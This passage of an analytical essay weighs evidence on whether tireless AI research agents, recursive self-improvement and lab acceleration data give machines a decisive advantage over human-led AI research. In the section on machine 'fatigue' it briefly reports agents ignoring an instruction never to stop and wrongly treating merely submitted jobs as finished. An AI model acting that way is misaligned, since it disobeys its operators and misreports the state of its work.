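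The factor of 545 is very uncertain. A curve of best scores can never fall, so a power law tends to fit it well however the search works. When Li shuffled the experiments into random order, the fit still explained 81 percent of the variation on average, compared with 93 percent for the real order. The exponent also depends heavily on the ceiling, which nobody knows. If the ceiling is 0.994, as Li states elsewhere, the reported scores after 50 and 500 experiments (0.985 and 0.990) imply an exponent of about 0.35, and halving the gap to the ceiling would take only about seven times as many experiments.

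The data also have problems. The scores in the convergence analysis are well above the headline result of 0.925, and Li does not explain the difference. Li's counts of contaminated experiments and of experiments after the last fix add up to more than the total number of experiments. The designs' rankings on the validation and test data were only moderately correlated, at 0.71. The run is good evidence of diminishing returns but not of their exact rate.

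Knowledge gave the agents a better start than random choice would have. After 50 experiments they had reached 0.985, while 50 designs drawn at random from the same options reached 0.965. But the agents' 50 experiments exclude those run before the last bug fix, which had already given them weeks of results to draw on, so part of this lead came from earlier work.

### Ten weeks on one design

Safdar and Saadeldin had a single agent design an unusual image-recognition network, one that compares channels (the different features it detects) instead of positions in the image. Over about ten weeks, the agent tested roughly 100 hypotheses one at a time, using 2,400 hours of processor time. It began with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten categories, and raised the network's accuracy from 69.7 to 96.6 percent.

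The first hypothesis, adding a standard processing layer to each block of the network, produced 21.4 of those 26.9 points, or about 80 percent, and the rest came slowly.

| Hypotheses | Share accepted | Average gain when accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | 67% | 5.71 points |
| 7–13 | 71% | 0.32 points |
| 14–42 | 21% | 0.17 points |
| 43–67, with new tools | 38% | 0.19 points |

During the long plateau from hypothesis 14 to 42, the agent kept proposing reasonable changes to the settings. Few helped, and it did not detect that further changes of this kind were unlikely to help much. The researchers then gave it access to scientific papers and code repositories, permitted larger changes to the code, and told it to base its proposals on the literature. The share of hypotheses that changed the code itself rose from 5 to 76 percent, and the average gain per hypothesis roughly doubled.

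The language model was the same before and after, so something in the new arrangement ended the plateau. Because the researchers changed several things at once, they can't tell how much the literature contributed. The later gain, from 95.1 to 96.6 percent accuracy, was much smaller in points than the first jump, but it removed about 30 percent of the remaining errors.

Progress stalled again on ImageNet, a much larger collection of images. Only two of 18 hypotheses succeeded, and they raised accuracy from 77.65 to 77.91 percent. After its second success, the agent tried five narrow variations on the same idea, all of which failed. In its notes, it repeatedly recommended a "pivot to a fundamentally different operator family", but its next proposal was usually another small variation.

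Some results from the small images did not hold for larger problems. When the researchers moved to a bigger network and a set of 100 categories, three training choices that had helped became harmful, and the agent began to recheck them only after a person told it to. Karpathy's plan to tune small models and apply the results to larger ones faces the same risk, although his 20 improvements did carry over.

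One choice also mattered most in Li's run. The agents spent the first ten days on features designed for still images. They then tried V-JEPA 2, a model trained on video, and all of the 100 best designs used it. In both runs, a good idea helped far more than the many adjustments around it, and the number of experiments poorly predicted when the next such idea would come.

### Specialist agents with a shared record

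More agents can run more experiments, but each needs a record of what the others have tried. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), Ning, Li and colleagues divided the work among agents responsible for areas such as network design, data and training schedules. The agents ran 1,197 trials on three tasks, and nobody intervened during the search.

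The largest task was Parameter Golf, a contest to train the best language model that fits in 16 megabytes, with at most ten minutes of training on eight processors. The search started from a record on the public leaderboard. The first 200 trials improved the score by 0.73 percent and all 900 improved it by 0.81 percent, so the last 700 supplied only about a tenth of the gain.

On another task, training a small chatbot model, the agents improved the result by 38.7 percent in 200 trials. One agent replaced a slow method of calculation in the model, and others used the time saved to train on more data. This starting recipe had more room for improvement than a contest record that people had already worked hard to beat. On the third task, the agents cut the time to train an image classifier by 4.6 percent.

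Ning and colleagues also ran Parameter Golf without the shared record of past trials. The agents still knew the best score so far and started from the best code, but they couldn't see what had failed. They found three improvements in 200 trials, with none in the last 125, while agents with the record found 16. Without the record, 61.5 percent of trials exceeded the evaluation time limit, compared with 19 percent with it. Each condition had only one run, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

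### What resembles fatigue in machines

These agents don't get tired in the biological sense, because their parameters stay the same from the first experiment to the last. For the same reason, they don't learn from 10,000 experiments as a person would. They can carry forward only what fits in their notes and prompts. During long runs, they also make several kinds of mistakes that look much like a tired researcher's.

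Agents sometimes stop too early. Verdent cites a note in Karpathy's documentation that OpenAI's coding agent Codex didn't work with autoresearch because it ignored the instruction never to stop. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent sometimes treated its work as finished when it had only submitted a job, and sometimes treated waiting jobs as running. Safdar and Saadeldin could fix such faults by rewriting the instructions, but only after each fault had appeared.

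Agents also repeat themselves. When Ning and colleagues had one general-purpose agent do all the work on Parameter Golf, about 10 percent of its proposals were near-duplicates, compared with 2 percent for the specialists. It submitted 32 trials built around a single idea that crashed before training began. Evolving programs similarly tend to restore lines that an earlier edit deleted. *A-Train* (2026) describes an agent that speeds up model training, with a log linking every submitted change to its result so that the agent doesn't retry a failed version.

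An agent given a full log may not use it. Two methods in Ferreira and colleagues' comparison gave a language model the complete history of trials, including those that had run out of memory. Their later proposals still ran out of memory 48 and 61 percent of the time, about as often as random settings. Stronger models did better at this when they edited the code. After many weeks, Safdar and Saadeldin's log had grown too long for the agent to take in properly. Having the agent write and periodically update a short summary made its later proposals more coherent.

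Safdar and Saadeldin's agent showed something like discouragement. After a bold idea failed, it made cautious proposals for several turns, although the rules still allowed bold ones. The researchers attribute most of its preference for small steps to the keep-or-discard rule, but not this spell of caution, which appeared to come from the model itself.

Restarting the agent can clear a confused context, much as Sotala suggested restoring a digital mind from a rested snapshot. Ning and colleagues used short sessions that each began with a fresh selection from the shared record. Unlike a person who remembers yesterday's work after sleeping, a restarted agent has only the information in the record.

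The equipment doesn't always run continuously either. Li's processors spent only 31 percent of the available time training models, because of scheduling gaps, data preparation and evaluation.

### Human and machine returns to time

Testing whether an agent's stamina gives it an advantage requires comparing how much people and agents gain from additional time. METR, a research organization that measures AI abilities, made this comparison in 2024 with RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning research tasks. It compared AI agents with 61 human experts, who made 71 eight-hour attempts. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high, according to the abstract that Longterm Wiki reproduces.

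The 32 hours were spread over separate attempts, so no expert worked for 32 hours straight. The agents produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as the experts, but they gained less from extra time. The experts could also use language models, according to *WeirdML Time Horizons*.

RE-Bench describes agents from 2024, and current ones can use much more time. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that agents can complete MirrorCode benchmark tasks that would take people weeks. The agents have to recreate complex programs in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Earlier METR results include the reimplementation of a 16,000-line program. In these tasks the original program defines the correct result, so they don't show how agents would do on a research problem where nobody knows how much improvement is possible.

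Machine-learning competitions are closer to research. *Pro² Agent* (2026) describes a system tested on all 75 competitions in MLE-Bench, which compares agents' results with those of human entrants. With 48 hours, the system reached a medal-winning score in 76 percent of them, and extra time was still bringing new medals. This is evidence that its results don't level off early, but it comes from one run at each time limit and doesn't show how much the human entrants would have gained from the same extra hours.

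Time alone is an incomplete measure because an agent can use a lot of computing in an hour. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a cost-based measure that METR calls the expenditure horizon, which is the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it.

Suppose an agent can make a program 5 percent faster for $100, while an engineer charges $1,000. A 20 percent speedup might cost $80,000 with the agent and $50,000 with the engineer, because the agent's later experiments rarely help. The expenditure horizon, beyond which people would make more progress for the same money, lies somewhere between those two cases. An agent that runs past it may still make progress.

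Measuring this requires a good record of what people achieve at each level of effort. 4o4 AI's *Evidence on AI R&D progress from NanoGPT* summarizes METR's use of one such record, from a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Years of human entries show how the effort needed for each further improvement has changed, and agents can attempt the same task under comparable conditions. But the contest model has 124 million parameters, and the changes that speed up its training may not matter for a model with 100 billion or more.

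## Does tireless search give machines a decisive advantage?

The expenditure horizon compares people and agents on a single task. A decisive advantage in self-improvement would mean that improvement led by machines kept outpacing improvement led by people, even when the people had the same computers and models. A machine that gets ahead once and then improves at everyone else's pace has only a lead, which people may be able to close with money or hardware. For the lead to keep growing, each improvement has to speed up the next enough to offset the next one being harder to find.

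### The intelligence explosion

The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic version of this argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that this would cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

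In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers spelled out that Good's reasoning depends on more intelligence bringing at least proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 percent more capable than its designers can build one 10 percent more capable than itself, and so on, the gains compound without limit. If each gain is only half the last, capability levels off about 21 percent above where the designers started. Both series consist of machines that build better machines, so Good's reasoning alone doesn't distinguish between them.

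Chalmers also describes a version that involves only speed. Suppose the designers of computers are programs, and they need two years of work to double computer speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one year because the designers think twice as fast, and the next takes six months. All the doublings together take four years. This assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of work, which the searches in earlier sections give little reason to expect.

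### Evolution as a precedent

Chalmers supports the first step, getting to human-level machines, with an argument from biology. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do the same, probably faster. If they did it by artificial evolution, they could then improve the algorithm, run it for longer, and expect to get something more intelligent than a person. Biological evolution is the most encouraging precedent for tireless search because it relied mainly on repetition.

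Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom object in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) that evolution's success in producing intelligence on Earth may tell us very little about how many attempts such a success usually takes. Observers exist only on planets where intelligence evolved. In a large enough universe, there will be observers whether intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in ten or on one in 10<sup>20</sup>, and all of them will find that evolution succeeded on their own planet.

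The strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. On one view, a person should favor hypotheses on which more observers exist, and so those on which intelligence evolves easily. On another, existing gives no such reason, and the objection stands. Shulman and Bostrom also look for evidence that avoids the problem. Octopuses and crows solve problems well, and their ancestors separated from ours long before either lineage had a complex brain. Human observers could have existed without clever octopuses, so the evolution of clever octopuses suggests that this part of the path isn't extraordinarily unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the origin of life, which programmers don't need to repeat, and about the last stretch from clever animals to people, which programmers do need to repeat.

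Even if evolution was not lucky, it took a lot of computation. In a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI from biological comparisons, Ajeya Cotra estimated that nervous systems have performed about 10<sup>41</sup> operations since they first appeared. She assumed that about 10<sup>21</sup> animals were alive at any time over roughly a billion years, each with a brain like a small worm's that performed about 10<sup>4</sup> operations a second.

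The largest AI training runs of 2026 probably use about 10<sup>27</sup> operations, a hundred trillion times fewer than evolution's total. If such a run takes three months, the same computers would need 25 trillion years to match evolution, working without a pause. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used in training runs has been growing by a factor of four or five a year. At that rate, if anyone could pay for it, training runs would close the gap in 20 to 23 years.

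The figure could be too high, because evolution mostly selected for things other than intelligence, and a programmer could select for intelligence directly. It could also be too low, because it counts only the brains, and a faithful rerun would also have to simulate the world they lived in. Modern AI was developed differently, by using gradients to train models on text that people had already written. Evolution shows that blind search can produce intelligence at least once, with more computation than any computer can perform, but this doesn't make blind search a practical way to improve a machine that already exists.

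### A feedback model

In a simple model of self-improvement, each doubling of a machine's capability takes three times as many trials as the one before, because the easy improvements are found first. Each doubling also lets the machine run trials faster. Whether capability explodes depends on how much faster.

| Doubling | Trials needed | Time if each doubling doubles the trial rate | Time if each doubling quadruples it |
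|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2nd | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 3rd | 9 | 2.25 | 0.56 |
| 4th | 27 | 3.38 | 0.42 |
| 10th | 19,683 | 38.4 | 0.08 |

In the third column, each doubling takes 3/2 as long as the one before. This is recursive self-improvement, because each improvement makes the machine better at finding the next. The machine never stops improving, but its progress slows down. In the last column, each doubling takes 3/4 as long as the one before, so the total time never exceeds 1/(1 − 3/4) = 4 units, however many doublings there are. A real machine would reach some limit on hardware or on the task before then, but until it did, its progress would look like Good's explosion.

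Running without rest raises the starting rate but doesn't change the ratio between successive doubling times. A machine that never stops runs its trials 4.38 times as fast as one that runs only during office hours, which divides every entry in a column by 4.38. If the unit is a year of office hours, the accelerating machine completes all its doublings in eleven months instead of four years. The slowing machine still slows down, and its lead over an identical machine that runs only during office hours approaches a limit of 3.6 doublings, or about a factor of twelve.

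That is a substantial lead, but anyone can start to close it by running the other machine at night. Tirelessness can't improve the ratio further, because the machine was already tireless before its first improvement and can't become more so. Anything that grows with capability can change the ratio, such as better choices of what to try, trials that use fewer resources, or more copies running on the same hardware.

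### How steeply improvements get harder

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), of the research group Forethought, tried to estimate the ratio for AI software in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They consider a point at which AI systems do all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Doubling the software's efficiency then allows twice as many AI researchers to run, which corresponds to the column where the trial rate doubles. Progress accelerates if each doubling of efficiency takes less than twice as much research as the doubling before it.

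Their measure is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research effort doubles. They consider values from 0.4 to 3.6, with a middle value of 1.2. In the table's terms, each doubling takes 5.7 times as much work as the last at the low end, 1.8 times as much in the middle and 1.2 times as much at the high end. So each doubling might take almost three times, nine tenths or six tenths as long as the last, respectively. Existing data can't exclude either a rapid slowdown or a rapid speed-up.

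From these and other inputs, Davidson and Houlden estimate a chance of about 60 percent that such a process would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. These estimates come from a model with very uncertain inputs, and they apply only if full automation has happened. I read them mainly as a sign that a burst of several years' progress is easier to justify than an endless explosion, because software efficiency has limits too.

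### Computing for experiments

The model assumes that a faster researcher can always run more trials. In AI research, though, a trial often means training a network, which takes chips, and thinking ten times as fast doesn't make the training finish sooner. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 Compute Went to Experiments* (2025) estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing went to experiments and other research, and only a minority to the final training of the models it released.

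Economists describe this kind of dependence with a standard formula. With research labor *L* and computing for experiments *C*, both equal to 1 today and equally important, research output is

output = (½ × *L*<sup>*ρ*</sup> + ½ × *C*<sup>*ρ*</sup>)<sup>1/*ρ*</sup>

The number *ρ* describes how well labor and computing can replace each other. If *ρ* is negative and computing stays fixed, even unlimited labor can't raise output above a ceiling. The ceiling is 2 when *ρ* is −1, 5.7 when it is −0.4, and 32 when it is −0.2. As *ρ* approaches zero, the ceiling rises without limit.

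Kwa, a researcher at METR, applies the strictest version to programming. If half the work is not coding, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of that other work, then infinitely fast coding can at most double total output. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with these assumptions.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson replied to the computing argument. Researchers who are short of chips can run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully and stop the hopeless ones early. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. The weak point in this reply is that results from small experiments may not carry over to large models. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent found that three choices that had helped a small network harmed a larger one. If the important ideas can be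 tested only on large models, small experiments are a poor substitute.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies to estimate how easily labor can replace computing. Labor replaced computing easily in one version of the analysis but could hardly replace it at all in the other, which allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models. The answer depends on which version is right, and the data are not enough to tell. Whitfill and Anson Ho later argued in an Epoch AI article that the debate needs controlled experiments.

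### Slow tests and goals that resist scoring

Some trials have to happen in the world. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) use medicine as an example in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risks to patients. They expect human and organizational change to set the pace of societal change more than AI's capabilities do. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by two of the same writers, compared AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed a great deal without escaping human control.

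This bottleneck matters less for self-improvement than for the consequences of self-improvement. A machine that improves training code needs chips and electricity but not patients. Kapoor and colleagues also treat bottlenecks as a starting point for analysis, because people can sometimes remove them. For example, they ask what prevents more drug testing from being done in simulation.

Their other objection applies directly to AI research. Most tests of progress toward recursive self-improvement use tasks where a program can check the answer, and Kapoor and colleagues see "a growing chasm" between AI performance on these tasks and on open-ended work. They had leading agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test as models improve, since the result covers only 2026 agents and could soon be out of date.

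One could reply that open-ended research may not be necessary. Language models acquired most of their general abilities from training on one narrow, perfectly scorable task, predicting the next piece of text. A search that only lowered prediction error might still produce a more capable model, including one with better research judgment. The laboratories' own data provide early evidence on whether prediction error is a good enough guide.

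### Anthropic's rate of progress

The best evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

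The published part is based on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4.

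METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers are confident that faster growth in training computing doesn't explain it, and that they found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the redactions include the bottleneck analysis. Outsiders therefore can't check the finding that bears most directly on the feedback ratio.

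Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the researchers' speed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much more:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training computing. If each normally supplies half, and computing keeps growing as before, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
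2. Better algorithms take both labor and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and can replace each other smoothly, which is the case where *ρ* is zero, output grows with the square root of labor. Two to three times the output then takes four to nine times the labor.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra suggests, the figure may be around ten.

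Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which fits, although people are not good at judging how much faster a tool makes them. If the strict version of the bottleneck argument were right, even a tenfold speed-up in labor would not have doubled the pace, so either substitution is easier than that version assumes or something besides AI contributed to the increase.

The blogger nostalgebraist argues for the second possibility in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step. Nobody credited AI assistance, because coding agents were too weak at the time. Progress in Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount only in late 2025, and this might be the same gain arriving a year later.

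METR partly agrees, since it thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. Its reasons for thinking that AI now accounts for most of it are redacted. In the public data, as nostalgebraist reads them, each company's progress was roughly steady both before and after its break. In an explosion, progress would keep accelerating. A single step up to a faster steady pace fits either a one-time gain or a feedback ratio close to 1, with growing help from AI just offsetting the growing difficulty. One year of data isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

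Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for accelerating progress. The threshold is met when progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones.

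### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different measure, the pretraining loss, which is the error language models make when predicting unseen text before any further training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the company's figures for 13 models, with the loss measured on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

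*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation for the break that doesn't involve self-improvement. It notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the company's president described the model released around the time of the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. A company that fixes such a problem can apply its accumulated ideas and spare computing power within a few months. The loss would then drop quickly for a while and return to a slower trend when the backlog ran out. Data from 2027 should show whether this slowdown happens.

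Other measures of capability don't show the same break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a research note in which METR hypothesizes that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in the response *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. So a steep fall in one very precise score doesn't translate directly into better research ability. A kernel's speed and a circuit's voltage posed the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

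### Google DeepMind's account

Google DeepMind has been the most explicit in crediting self-improvement. Its head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said on the company's podcast on November 19, 2026 that AI agents already control part of the computing used to develop the next Gemini models, and use it to run experiments. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, he also said that the laboratory is still far from a complete cycle, in which a system would develop successive generations of models without people. Google has not disclosed how much computing the agents control or how much of Gemini's improvement they produced.

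Ten days later, in an interview with the *Financial Times*, he attributed Gemini's recent jump to self-improvement. He also said in the interview, which appears in Arabic in Stephen Morris's *DeepMind: Our AI Models Improve Themselves* (2026), that nothing had changed overnight. Investments the company had chosen six or seven months earlier were producing results one by one. Both explanations can be true if people chose the directions and agents did much of the work, but in that case the agents' stamina helped carry out a human plan.

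### Trial and error, reasoning, copying and speed

None of the three companies has published how much each source contributed to its gains, so any estimate is a judgment based on indirect evidence.

Working all hours could provide 4.38 times the labor, which by Cotra's square-root rule would by itself make algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast and overall progress about 1.5 times as fast. These figures are upper limits because chips were already running experiments at night when people planned all the research, and an agent can work overnight only on tasks that don't need somebody's answer first. The gain would also happen only once, and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas would gradually offset it.

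The limit of 4.38 does not apply to speed or copying. In METR's 2024 comparison, agents already produced and tested solutions more than ten times as fast as experts, and a laboratory can run as many copies as its chips allow. Both speed and the number of copies grow with each improvement in efficiency, so unlike tirelessness they can affect the feedback ratio. Amdahl's law still limits the gain from extra copies, and all copies share the same computing supply for experiments.

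Evolutionary trial and error, which varies candidates and keeps those that score well, seems to account for a smaller share. Its clearest documented effect on a leading model is AlphaEvolve's 1 percent cut in Gemini's training time. Karpathy's autoresearch achieved a larger cut, but on a small, less heavily optimized model. In both cases, a language model that had learned from human work proposed the changes. The long runs with a single agent also suggest a smaller role for trial and error, since one well-chosen idea usually improved results more than hundreds of adjustments did, and the loop mainly served to reject ideas that failed.

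That job is essential, because informed guesses about neural networks are often wrong and only a trial reveals it. But reasoning about what to try reduces the number of trials from evolution's scale to a few hundred, and it is also the part most likely to improve as models do. If machine-led research ever gains a permanent lead over human research, the cause will probably be better proposals and cheaper experiments, with tirelessness making it happen sooner.

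The laboratories' figures don't show that tireless search has given machines a decisive advantage. They compare people using today's models with people using weaker ones or none. Showing a decisive advantage would require comparing research led by agents with research led by people using the same agents. The closest public test is AIDE²'s much smaller comparison between an evolved agent and one built by people, which ended in a tie.
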